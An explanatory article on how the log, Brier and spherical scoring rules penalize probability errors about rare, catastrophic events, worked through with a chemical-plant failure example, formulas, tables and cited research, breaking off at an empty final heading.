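# How log, Brier and spherical scores penalize errors about rare and catastrophic events

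## What do the three scores measure, and what counts as an error about a rare event?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what then happened. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasters, some university teachers use them to mark exams, and engineers train machine-learning models by adjusting the model until its average score stops improving. Three common rules are the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score. Under all three, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The rules differ in how much they penalize a wrong probability, and the differences can be very large when the event almost never happens.

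Suppose the control software of a chemical plant has a 1% chance of a serious failure in the coming year, and a model estimates the chance at 0.1%. The estimate is off by 0.9 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice in a rain forecast. But it also understates the risk tenfold, and a plant manager who relied on it would be underprepared for a failure.

This is a yes-or-no forecast of whether the plant fails. The true probability of failure is q (here 0.01), and the reported probability is p (here 0.001). Since the plant will in the end either fail or not, "true" means the chance of failure given everything that could be known about the case beforehand. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that nobody ever sees that number. A score depends only on the reported probability and the outcome.

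### Why the honest report wins

Scoring a forecast by the distance between the reported probability and the outcome rewards forecasters for calling rare events impossible. If p is the reported probability of a failure, the loss is 1 − p if the failure happens and p if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% and reports 1% has an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198. Reporting 0% cuts the expected loss to 0.01, about half as much. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise on the general result that, under this rule, the best report is 0 whenever the true probability is below one half and 1 whenever it is above.

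Squaring the distance cures this, and the squared distance is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event. If the true probability is q, the expected loss from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster's report p does not affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is uniquely best.

A score is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The log, Brier and spherical scores are all strictly proper.

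### The three formulas

Some authors write these scores as rewards and others as losses. Here they are all losses, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The letter r stands for √(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Score | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |
| Brier | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Spherical | 1 − p/r | 1 − (1 − p)/r |

The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score that would give them no reason to do either. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both classes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the version in the table. According to McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, the halved version is now more common for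 two outcomes.

McCutcheon credits the log score to the statistician I. J. Good. In his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, Good suggested a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. The connection is easiest to see with base-2 logarithms, where the loss measures, in bits, how much the forecaster still had to learn from the outcome. A report of 50% has a loss of one bit whether or not the event happens. The score is proper because the expected loss, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens only when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and therefore p = q.

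The spherical score came out of psychology in the 1960s. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, traces it to Thornton Roby, who used it in an experiment on 24 college students for the US Air Force. In *Belief States* (1964), Roby describes how the students watched draws from an urn of blue and white chips and spread 12 betting points over four possible proportions of blue. If the score had simply been proportional to the points on the right answer, the best plan would have been to put everything on the likeliest proportion. Roby therefore divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared bets. For a bet of 6, 3, 2 and 1 points, the squares sum to 50, whose square root is about 7.07, so the bet scores roughly 0.85, 0.42, 0.28 or 0.14, depending on which proportion is correct. Under this rule, the best plan is to split the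 points in proportion to the probabilities.

The reason is geometrical. A yes-or-no report can be drawn as an arrow with coordinates p and 1 − p. Dividing the arrow by its length r puts its tip on a circle (or a sphere, if there are three outcomes), so only its direction matters. The expected score is best when the arrow points the same way as the one drawn from the true probabilities.

### Absolute and relative error

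The model's error about the plant can be measured in absolute or relative terms. The absolute error is the difference between the reported and true probabilities, which is 0.9 percentage points, and the relative error is their ratio, which is a factor of ten.

A second model reports 49.1% for an event with a true probability of 50%. Its absolute error is again 0.9 points, but its report is less than 2% too low. Over 10,000 plants, users of the first model expect 10 failures and get about 100, while users of the second expect 4,910 and get about 5,000. Both models miss about 90 failures, so it is sensible to care about absolute error. For rare dangers, however, relative error is often what makes a plan fail. A manager who hires repair crews based on the first forecast has a tenth of the crews needed, while one who relies on the second is barely short.

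The Brier score's expected loss from a mistake depends only on the difference p − q, so it is the same for both mistakes, 0.009² = 0.000081.

McCutcheon quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected in 1998 to the log score's sensitivity to ratios between tiny probabilities. Selten argued that there is seldom a good theoretical reason to call something a one-in-100,000 chance rather than one in ten billion, yet the log score can make a comparison of two theories depend on that choice. McCutcheon replies that in many cases the difference hardly affects the average score. If a coin toss has a third outcome, "other", for landing on its edge or flying off into space, the exact tiny probability a forecaster gives it makes little difference on average. Selten's objection seems much stronger for one in ten billion than for the plant, where past records might well be enough to distinguish 1%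 from 0.1%.

### The loss after the event and the loss on average

If the plant fails, the model's Brier loss is (1 − 0.001)² = 0.998. This is the penalty after the event, meaning the loss on a single forecast once the outcome is known. An honest report of 1% would have had a loss of 0.980, which is nearly as large. Even a forecaster who gives a rare event exactly the right probability takes a heavy loss when it happens, so a large penalty alone doesn't show that the model was wrong.

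Now say the plant runs safely. The model loses 0.000001 and the honest forecaster 0.0001, so the wrong report has beaten the right one. That will be the result in 99 cases out of 100, each time by a margin of 0.000099. In the remaining case the wrong report does worse by 0.0179. Weighting the two margins by how often they occur gives

0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081,

which is (p − q)² again. This is the expected penalty, the average extra loss from reporting p when the true probability is q.

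People who call a score "harsh" often confuse the penalty after the event with the expected penalty. The log score's infinite loss for a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happened is a penalty after the event. A score's tail weight is part of the expected penalty, because it measures how strongly the score penalizes, on average, a small error at a given probability.

Bickel (2007) shows in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that the three scores always rank forecasters in the same order on a single yes-or-no event, because each score improves as the probability given to the actual outcome rises. ("Quadratic" is another name for the Brier score, up to sign and scale.) The scores differ in the size of the gaps between forecasters, and those gaps determine who has the better total over many forecasts.

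### Putting the scores on one scale

Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the best report. Brier's original formula, for example, gives twice the modern score. The raw numbers therefore cannot be compared across scores. When the plant fails, the model's log loss is 6.9 and its Brier loss is 0.998, but multiplying the Brier score by ten would make the Brier loss the larger of the two.

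Only straight-line changes to a proper score are sure to keep it proper. MacKay, who won the University of York mathematics department's first football prediction tournament, warns that a bonus for passing some threshold, or a prize for the winner alone, generally destroys propriety, because players in second or third place near the end do better by gambling on bolder probabilities than the ones they believe.

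Bickel put the three scores on a common scale by fixing two points, so that certainty in the right answer scores 1 and a fifty-fifty report scores 0. The scores could not be stretched to the same range because the log score has no worst value. Expressed as losses, the two points become 0 for certainty in the right answer and 1 for fifty-fifty. Multiplying the formulas in the table by 4 for Brier, 1.443 for log and 3.414 for spherical gives these losses, with the log loss in bits.

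Bickel argues for the scale on the grounds that perfect knowledge should get the same score under every rule, as should complete ignorance. This is reasonable for exam questions but less so for rare failures, because someone who knew nothing about a particular plant except how often such plants fail would never report 50%. The choice of fixed point also changes the multipliers. On Bickel's scale, the spherical score's multiplier is 2.37 times the log score's. If the two scores instead had to give the same penalty when an event happens after a report of 1%, it would be 4.65 times the log score's. Any claim that one score penalizes a mistake three times as heavily as another score does therefore depends on the scale, but a comparison of two mistakes' expected penalties under the same score does not.

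The scale of a score may also affect the probabilities people report, although in theory it shouldn't. Bickel cites a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which the choice among the three rules had little effect on subjects' reports, but steeper scaling tended to lower the probability they gave to the most likely answer.

### When the choice of score matters

A forecaster who knew that the plant's risk was 1%, and who wanted only the best expected score, would report 1% under all three rules, so the choice of rule would not affect the report. The choice matters when the forecaster or model gets the probability wrong, which in practice is nearly always.

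*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) sorts the reasons into the forecaster's incentives and limits on information, computation and communication. One of its examples has the same numbers as the plant. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test comes up positive ten times as often for those who have it as for those who don't. After a positive result, the probability of disease is about 1%. A model that never received the test result, or couldn't use it, would still report 0.1%. With five tests, the probability is harder to work out because the tests' errors may be correlated, and a reasoner who treats them as independent will overreact.

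Incentives can lead forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe. A forecaster who fears a large loss has a reason to move a report towards 50%, which exaggerates the risk of a rare event. Bickel calculated the size of this shift under one standard model of risk aversion and found it smallest with the log score over a wide range of probabilities. Close to 0 and 1, where the probabilities of rare risks lie, the shift was smaller with the Brier and spherical scores.

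Coarse reporting units can prevent forecasters from reporting low probabilities accurately. Roby's students overestimated very low probabilities on average, and Roby suspected that this was partly because they bet in twelfths, which made 8.3% the smallest report above zero. Suppose a yes-or-no event has a true probability of 1%, and a forecaster using these units must choose between 0 and 8.3%. Compared with reporting 1%, reporting 0 raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0001, while reporting 8.3% raises it by about 0.0054, so 0 is better. The spherical score also favours 0. Under the log score, the forecaster should report 8.3%, because reporting 0 risks an unlimited loss.

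## What does each score charge when an event given almost no probability happens?

Only the log score has an unlimited loss. Under the Brier and spherical scores, a forecaster can lose at most 1 on a single yes-or-no forecast. The table gives the loss for various reported probabilities if the plant fails.

| Reported probability of failure | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.810 | 0.890 |
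| 1% | 4.61 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.999998 | 0.999999 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

If the plant fails, reporting 0.1% instead of the correct 1% adds 2.30 to the log loss, 0.018 to the Brier loss and 0.009 to the spherical loss. Every further tenfold cut in the reported probability adds another 2.30 to the log loss. The Brier and spherical losses barely change because they are already close to their maximum when the reported probability is 1%.

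Bickel's scale gives a score of 1 for certainty in the right answer and 0 for a fifty-fifty report. On this scale, a forecaster who reports zero probability before a failure scores −3 under Brier, about −2.41 under spherical and minus infinity under log. The lowest possible Brier score is −3, and the log score falls below that when the forecaster gave the failure a probability under one in 16. If a plant has a 1% risk of failure, a forecaster who honestly reports 1% scores −5.64 under log when it fails, but only one in a hundred such plants fails.

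### Why the Brier and spherical scores barely separate 1% from one in a million

Near zero, each percentage point that a forecaster takes off the reported probability raises the Brier loss by about 0.02 and the spherical loss by about 0.01. A forecaster at 1% has only one point left to take off, so lowering the report to 0.1%, one in a million or zero adds at most about 0.02 to the Brier loss and 0.01 to the spherical loss. The increase in log loss depends on the ratio between the two reports. Going from 1% to one in a million divides the probability by ten thousand, which raises the log loss by 9.2.

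Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave one chance in a million to a disaster that happened trails one who gave it 1% by only about 0.02. The first forecaster can make that up on a single election question by giving the correct outcome 50% when the other gives it 48%. Under the log score, that would take about 226 such questions.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a critique of how researchers test AI forecasting, gives an example with 100 questions. Half are coin-flips, and half concern events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flips, so its average Brier loss is 0.125. Another knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but has some skill on the coin-flips, which lowers its loss on them from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster wins, with an average loss of about 0.1. It also wins under the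 log score, but by a much smaller margin. If it earns the 0.15 with well-calibrated reports of 82% and 18%, its average log loss is 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the first forecaster.

For forecasts in the middle of the range, the Brier and log scores are close relatives. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, relates the Brier score for single events to a second-order approximation of the log score. Expanding −ln p around a report of 50% gives

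−ln p ≈ 0.193 + 2(1 − p)²,

which is twice the Brier loss plus a constant. After a report of 40%, the approximation is 0.913 and the true log loss is 0.916. After a report of 1% they are 2.15 and 4.61, and after 0.1% they are 2.19 and 6.91. Someone who grades forecasts of close elections could therefore use either score and notice little difference, but someone who grades forecasts of rare failures could not.

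In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) argues that the score gives counterintuitive results in simple cases. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% gets a better average Brier score than a forecast of 25%, because it is off by 10 percentage points rather than 15. Likewise, if the chance is one in 1,000, a forecast of zero scores better on average than a forecast of one in 400. Yet the event will sooner or later happen to the forecaster who ruled it out, and when it does, the Brier loss is 1 for the forecast of zero and 0.995 for the forecast of one in 400. Jewson prefers to rank forecasters by likelihood, meaning the probability they gave to everything that happened, which produces the same order as total log loss. That seems right for a warning system, but less clearly so for a user who would take an expensive precaution at 25% but not at 10%, because when the true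 chance is 10%, that user is better off with the forecast of zero.

### Selten's objections to the log score

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objected to the log score's infinite loss, partly because it outweighs everything else a forecaster has done. A forecaster who does very well on 999 of 1,000 questions but reports zero for one event that happens has an infinite total loss, and so ranks below a rival who reported 50% every time, for a total of 693. A third forecaster who makes the same mistake and does very badly on the other 999 questions ties with the first.

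Selten also objected to the log score's sensitivity to ratios between tiny probabilities. If an event happens, the log losses for his example forecasts of one in 100,000 and one in ten billion differ by 11.5, while the Brier losses differ by 0.00002. Selten thought the log score implied a value judgment that calling an extremely improbable event impossible is "an unforgivable sin".

The usual defense of the log score's infinite loss is that a forecaster who reports zero claims the event is impossible, and the event refutes that claim. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, explains that if the events are independent, adding up log losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities the forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. The total therefore measures how probable the forecaster considered the whole run of events. A single zero makes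 the product zero, which means the forecaster considered that run impossible, however good the forecasts on the other 999 questions were.

This is convincing for a theory that somebody means literally, but less so for a person who types 0% to mean "too small to bother with". Greenberg was designing an app to train people in estimating probabilities, and wanted a score with a lower limit despite the log score's attractions. Banning reports of exactly zero would not have been enough, because the log loss keeps growing as the reported probability shrinks, reaching 20.7 at one in a billion. A beginner could make one terrible guess and never recover. Greenberg also speculates that a few such losses would make people too timid.

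The best answer to the objection about tiny differences comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. Suppose a manager trusts two models equally, one giving a 1% risk of failure and the other 0.1%, and the plant fails. The first model gave the failure ten times the probability, so the manager should now trust it ten times as much as the other, or 91% to 9%. Their log losses differ by 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. Bickel notes that the log score is the only one consistent with weighting forecasters in this way. On this view, the ratio between two tiny probabilities matters because it is evidence about which model describes the plant better.

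Neyman recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it gives experts a reason to think hard before reporting an extremely low one. A forecaster with no grounds for choosing between two tiny probabilities can report the larger one. Reporting one in 100,000 instead of one in ten billion adds only about 0.00001 to the log loss if the event doesn't happen.

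### Judging a forecast only by what happened

A score is local if the loss depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. When there are three or more outcomes, the log score is the only proper local score, apart from changes of scale. McCutcheon credits this theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, whose 1960s proof assumed that the score was a differentiable function of the probability. McCutcheon shows that the theorem holds without that assumption. Benedetti similarly derives the log score by requiring a measure of forecast quality to be additive, local and strictly proper.

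For a yes-or-no event, locality is no reason to prefer any of the three scores. Reporting a probability p of failure also means reporting 1 − p for no failure, so for a given outcome each score depends only on p.

With more than two outcomes, the Brier score can rank a forecaster above another who gave the actual result a higher probability. MacKay gives a case in which a forecaster who gave it 50% ranks above one who gave it 55%. Suppose one forecaster gives a football match a 55% chance of a home win, 45% of a draw and 0% of an away win, and another gives 50%, 25% and 25%. The home side wins. Under Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for all the outcomes, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. The second's is smaller, 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, because that forecaster split the remaining probability evenly between the two results that didn't happen.

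For a rare danger the effect can be much larger. Suppose the plant can have a normal year, a minor fault or an explosion. One forecaster reports 98%, 1% and 1%, and another reports 50%, 50% and 0%. If the plant explodes, their Brier losses are 1.94 and 1.50, so the forecaster who ruled out the explosion beats the one who gave it 1%. In a normal year, though, the first forecaster wins easily. The spherical score ranks this pair correctly after an explosion, because it always gives the maximum loss to a report of zero for the actual outcome. But it can also reverse the order, since a forecaster who reported 50%, 49.2% and 0.8% would beat the one who gave the explosion 1%.

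Bickel checked how often such things matter in exams. Over five years, 1,030 Stanford students had assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions, and Bickel rescored their answers under all three rules. The choice of score hardly affected the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.991 between Brier and log. But on one question, 28% of the class under Brier and 31% under spherical would have been involved in a case where a student gave the right answer a higher probability than a classmate did but scored no better. An exam total smooths this out over 15 questions, which isn't possible for a safety record with only one explosion.

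### Clipping

Clipping reported probabilities, which means setting a floor and a ceiling on them, keeps the log loss finite. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which studies the confidence that AI agents report, uses a floor of one in a million. Any lower report counts as one in a million, so the largest possible log loss is 13.8. The paper also reports Brier scores, partly because agents can report probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where the log loss is large if the agent is wrong.

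The forecasting website Metaculus sets a much higher floor. According to its *Scores FAQ*, as of August 2026, forecasts on yes-or-no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%. The site's Baseline score is the log score on Bickel's scale, multiplied by 100, so a perfect forecast would score 100 and the worst allowed forecast scores −897. For questions about dates and quantities, where forecasters spread their probability over a range, Metaculus adds a small amount of probability evenly across the range to every forecast, so no value inside it has zero probability.

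The floor on forecast probabilities sets the maximum log loss. If an event happens after a forecaster called it impossible, the forecaster loses 6.9 under a floor of 0.1% and 13.8 under a floor of one in a million. Readers therefore need to know both floors when they compare average log losses from two studies.

Below the floor, the log score stops rewarding accuracy. Suppose the floor is 0.1% and the true risk is one in 100,000. Reports of zero, one in 100,000 and 0.1% all count as 0.1%, so they have the same loss whatever happens. The score is still proper, since no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability, but it is no longer strictly proper. Metaculus doesn't let forecasters enter a probability below 0.1%, so somebody who believes a risk is one in a million has to overstate it a thousandfold, and readers can't tell that forecaster from one who believes it is 0.1%. The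 Brier and spherical scores remain strictly proper down to zero, though the rewards for accuracy at such low probabilities are tiny.

Careless clipping can make zero the best report. Suppose a programmer applies the 0.001 floor only when the event happens, so that the loss is −ln(max(p, 0.001)). If the event doesn't happen, the loss is still −ln(1 − p), which keeps shrinking as p approaches zero. Lowering p below the floor therefore leaves the loss unchanged if the event happens and slightly reduces it if it doesn't. With a true risk of 0.05%, the expected loss is 0.00395 for an honest report and 0.00345 for a report of zero. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model to make forecasts, point out in *AlphaBet* that a log score with this kind of floor is not proper.

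Reporting zero can also give a lower expected loss than an honest report when the true risk is above the floor. At a true risk of 0.2%, twice the floor, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.0144, and a report of zero has 0.0138. Zero remains the best report up to about 2.7 times the floor, or 0.27%. The programmer can remove this incentive by clipping the report first and then using the clipped number to score both outcomes.

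Errors in the recorded outcomes are a reasonable argument for a floor. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1–5% when researchers used an automated search system to determine outcomes. If 1% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, an event that almost never happens will be recorded as happening about 1% of the time. A forecaster who correctly reports one in a million then takes a log loss of 13.8 for each such error, and clipped probabilities can get a better average log score than the true ones. A floor of about 1% would prevent most of that loss, but it would also score the plant model's report of 0.1% as if it were the correct 1%.

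## What does each score charge on average for misjudging a small risk?

Under each score, the expected penalty for a forecast is its expected loss minus the expected loss from forecasting the true risk. When the plant's true risk is 1% and the model forecasts 0.1%, the expected penalty under Brier is 0.000081.

Under the log score, the model's expected loss is 0.01 × 6.908 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.0701. Reporting the true probability, 0.01, gives an expected loss of 0.01 × 4.605 + 0.99 × 0.01005 = 0.0560, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. The difference, 0.0141, is the expected penalty.

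The same subtraction gives a formula for each score. In the table, r is √(p² + (1 − p)²) as before, and R is the same expression with q in place of p. The last two columns give the penalties for two errors of 0.9 percentage points, one about the plant and one about a fair coin.

| Score | Expected penalty | True 1%, reported 0.1% | True 50%, reported 49.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) | 0.0141 | 0.000162 |
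| Brier | (p − q)² | 0.000081 | 0.000081 |
| Spherical | R − (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))/r | 0.000041 | 0.000115 |

The log formula is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats it as one case of the divergence that every proper score has. In base-2 logarithms the 0.0141 becomes 0.020 bits, so the model's log penalty averages 0.020 bits more per plant than that of a forecaster who reports the true probability.

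The spherical penalty is R(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the arrows drawn from the origin to the reported and true probabilities. The arrows are about half a degree apart for the plant and about one degree apart for the coin, even though the two errors are the same size in percentage points. All the arrows end on the straight line that joins certainty of failure to certainty of no failure. The middle of that line is closest to the origin, so a step of a given size along the line turns the arrow most there.

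The scores are on different scales, so it is more useful to compare two errors under the same score. The average penalty for the error about the plant is 87 times the penalty for the error about the coin under the log score, equal to it under Brier, and 0.36 times as large under spherical. We can also compare each penalty with the expected loss that no forecaster can avoid. The model's error raises the expected loss on the plant above that minimum by 25% under the log score, 0.8% under Brier and 0.4% under spherical.

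### Tail weight

Suppose a forecaster lowers the reported probability of a plant failure, t, by a tiny amount. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that under every smooth proper score, the loss per unit of probability rises by (1 − t) × w(t) if the plant fails and falls by t × w(t) if it runs safely. Only the weight, w(t), differs from score to score.

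Since the event happens with probability q, the expected cost of the tiny step is

q(1 − t)w(t) − (1 − q)t w(t) = (q − t)w(t).

At t = q the cost is zero, which is why honest reporting is best. The further the report has already moved from the truth, the more the next step costs. Adding up all the steps between p and q gives the whole expected penalty:

expected penalty = ∫ |t − q| w(t) dt, for t between p and q.

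Tail weight is the value of w near zero. The function w is the second derivative of the best expected score, with the sign reversed when the score is a loss. Under Brier, the best expected loss is q(1 − q), whose second derivative is −2, so the weight is 2.

The best expected loss, plotted against the true probability, forms a curve. The expected loss from always reporting 0.1% is a straight line that touches the curve at 0.1%, where the report is correct, and lies above it everywhere else. The expected penalty is the vertical gap between the line and the curve. If the curve bends sharply near zero, the penalty grows quickly as the true probability moves away from 0.1%.

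MacKay gives the weights for all three scores. The right-hand columns below compare each score's weight at a small probability with its weight at 50%, so the score's scale doesn't affect the comparison.

| Score | Weight | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 2.8 | 25 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Brier | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 1/r³ | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

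The spherical score therefore gives small probabilities less relative weight than Brier does. MacKay suggests that it might suit finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased. That makes it an odd choice for someone mainly worried about rare failures. (Buja and colleagues list the Brier weight as 1 rather than 2, but a constant factor makes no difference to these comparisons.)

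The log score's weight also changes within the plant example, rising from 101 at 1% to 1,001 at 0.1%. As a result, most of the penalty comes from lowering the report below 0.5%. Lowering it from 1% to 0.5% adds 0.0019 to the expected log loss, and lowering it from 0.5% to 0.1% adds another 0.0121. The same two steps add 0.000025 and 0.000056 to the expected Brier loss.

For small errors, the expected penalty is roughly half the weight at the true probability times the squared error. This formula is exact for Brier and very close for the spherical score's penalty on the plant. For the log score it gives 0.0041, less than a third of the correct 0.0141, because it leaves out the rise in the weight below 1%. A report of 1.9% is too high by the same 0.9 points, but its log penalty is only 0.0026 because the weight falls between 1% and 1.9%.

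Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared the log and Brier scores directly in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*. They took a true probability of 0.1%, similar to one estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the city's earthquake. They multiplied the Brier score by a constant so that at this probability both scores had the same weight, and so the same penalty for a tiny error.

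The two penalties still diverge quickly as the error grows. On this common scale, a report of one in 10,000 has an expected penalty of 0.0014 under the log score and 0.0004 under Brier. A report of zero has an infinite penalty under the log score but only 0.0005 under Brier, the largest expected penalty for any underestimate. Serafini and colleagues also state the general rule behind Jewson's example, which is that under Brier a forecast of zero has a lower expected penalty than any forecast of more than twice the true probability. The scores therefore differ in shape as well as scale, so no multiplier can make them match.

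Whether this changes how forecasters rank depends on the forecasts. Bickel's exam scores hardly changed rank between Brier and log. But when Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, ranked ten people on their forecasts of the same 21 world events, the correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15. One forecaster, who tended to report extreme probabilities and was sometimes wrong, came third under Brier and last under log. The sample is too small to show how common such reversals are, but it does show that the choice of score can matter in practice.

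### When the log penalty is tiny too

The log score's expected penalty for misjudging a rare event can be very small, despite its reputation for severity. Suppose the true risk is one in a million and a model assigns it a probability of one in a billion, a thousandfold underestimate. If the event happens, the model's log loss is 20.7 instead of 13.8. That extra 6.9 applies in only one in a million cases on average, and in all the others the model scores slightly better than it would have with the true probability. The expected penalty is about 0.000006.

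Under the log score, reporting 49.1% for a fair coin has an expected penalty 27 times as large as that for the thousandfold underestimate. If a test mixed the two kinds of question equally, a developer would improve the average log loss far more by correcting the coin forecasts. The expected penalty for the thousandfold underestimate is about one in a trillion under Brier and half that under spherical.

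In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) show that for weights of the form 1/tᵃ, where a larger a means a heavier tail, the penalty for a given relative error is proportional to q²⁻ᵃ, where q is the true risk. The Brier weight is constant, so a = 0 and the penalty shrinks with the square of the true risk. Near zero, the log weight is close to 1/t, so a = 1 and the penalty shrinks in proportion to the risk.

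For a tiny risk that a forecaster underestimates m-fold, the formulas are approximately

log: (ln m − 1 + 1/m) × q

Brier: (1 − 1/m)² × q²

For a tenfold underestimate, the log penalty is about 1.4q. If one hazard is ten times rarer than another, the penalty for underestimating it tenfold is a tenth as large under the log score and a hundredth as large under Brier. The log score therefore preserves the importance of relative errors much better than Brier as risks get smaller, though not fully.

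Buja and colleagues describe a proper score that puts even more weight near zero. It is derived from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many simple classifiers into one, and its weight grows as 1/t^1.5 as t approaches zero. Under that score, reporting one in a billion for a one-in-a-million risk adds about 180 times as much to the average penalty as reporting 49.1% for the coin.

A score that penalizes a tenfold underestimate equally at every level of risk would need a weight that grows as 1/t² near zero. The Itakura-Saito loss, which Parulekar and Liu discuss, has this property. Researchers have used it to test estimates of how often small language models produce a particular rare output. They had reference values for the true probabilities from running each model on about four billion random inputs.

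A weight of 1/t² would cause trouble when forecasts are scored from outcomes alone. If the event doesn't happen, slightly lowering a report of t reduces the loss by t × w(t) per unit of probability, which would be 1/t for this weight. These reductions add up without limit as the report approaches zero, so a forecaster could receive an arbitrarily large reward by reporting a small enough probability. Honest reporting would still be best on average for any risk above zero, but there would be no perfect score to compare other forecasts against. Buja and colleagues' conditions for a loss with a lower limit exclude this case by requiring the weight to grow more slowly than 1/t² as t approaches zero.

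### What a small excess loss guarantees

A model's excess loss is the average of the expected penalties over all its forecasts, or how far its average expected loss exceeds the best possible. Nobody can measure it exactly, because it depends on the true probabilities, but the formulas show which mistakes a given excess would rule out. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) uses weight functions to derive general bounds on excess loss.

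Take a type of case in which every plant has the same true risk and gets the same report, and suppose the excess loss on that type is at most 0.0001. The log weight is never below 4, the Brier weight is always 2 and the spherical weight is never below 1. It follows that, whatever the true probability, the report is off by at most 0.71 percentage points under log, 1 point under Brier and 1.41 points under spherical. (The log version is an example of Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory.)

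Those limits are similar in absolute terms. For small risks, though, the log score's limit is much tighter than this general figure, because its weight there is far above 4. The first two columns of figures below assume an excess of 0.0001 on the type itself. The last column assumes an average excess of 0.0001 over a large dataset in which the type makes up one case in 1,000.

| Score | Possible reports for a true risk of 1% | Largest risk the model could underestimate tenfold | The same, if the type is 0.1% of the data |
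|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.87% to 1.15% | 0.007% | 7% |
| Brier | 0 to 2% | 1.1% | 35% |
| Spherical | 0 to 2.4% | 1.6% | 39% |

An excess of 0.0001 on the plants themselves rules out any report close to the model's 0.1% under the log score, but it doesn't rule out even a report of zero under the Brier and spherical scores.

Each score is on its own scale here. If all three were on Bickel's scale, where a fifty-fifty report always has a loss of 1, the limits for a tenfold underestimate would be 0.005% for log, 0.56% for Brier and 0.85% for spherical. The log limit would still be more than 100 times lower than the Brier limit.

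The last column of the table allows larger errors. If the plants make up a thousandth of the data and the model is perfect on everything else, an average excess of 0.0001 can mean an excess of 0.1 on the plants. The model could then report a tenth of the true risk for any plant with a risk of up to 7% under log, or about 35% under Brier. Under log, it still could not report exactly zero, but it could report about one in six million for a plant with a 1% risk. Under Brier, it could report zero for a plant with a 31% risk.

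So a good average log loss is weak evidence of accuracy on cases that make up a tiny part of the data. Parulekar and Liu make a related point about language models, which developers train to minimize average loss. They note that a model can do well on average and still produce very undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs. Averaging the loss over the plants alone would restore the stronger guarantee, but someone must first identify them as a type worth checking.

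## Does any score punish underestimating a risk more than overestimating it?

The answer depends on which overestimate we compare with which underestimate. If the plant's true risk is 1%, the model's report of 0.1% is too low by 0.9 percentage points, or by a factor of ten. A report of 1.9% is too high by the same number of percentage points, while a report of 10% is too high by the same factor. The expected penalties for these three reports are as follows.

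| Score | Reported 0.1% | Reported 1.9% | Reported 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.0141 | 0.0026 | 0.0713 |
| Brier | 0.000081 | 0.000081 | 0.0081 |
| Spherical | 0.000041 | 0.000042 | 0.0050 |

The log score penalizes the 0.1% report 5.4 times as much as the 1.9% report. The Brier score penalizes the two equally, and the spherical score penalizes the 0.1% report slightly less. All three scores penalize the 0.1% report less than the 10% report.

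### Equal errors in percentage points

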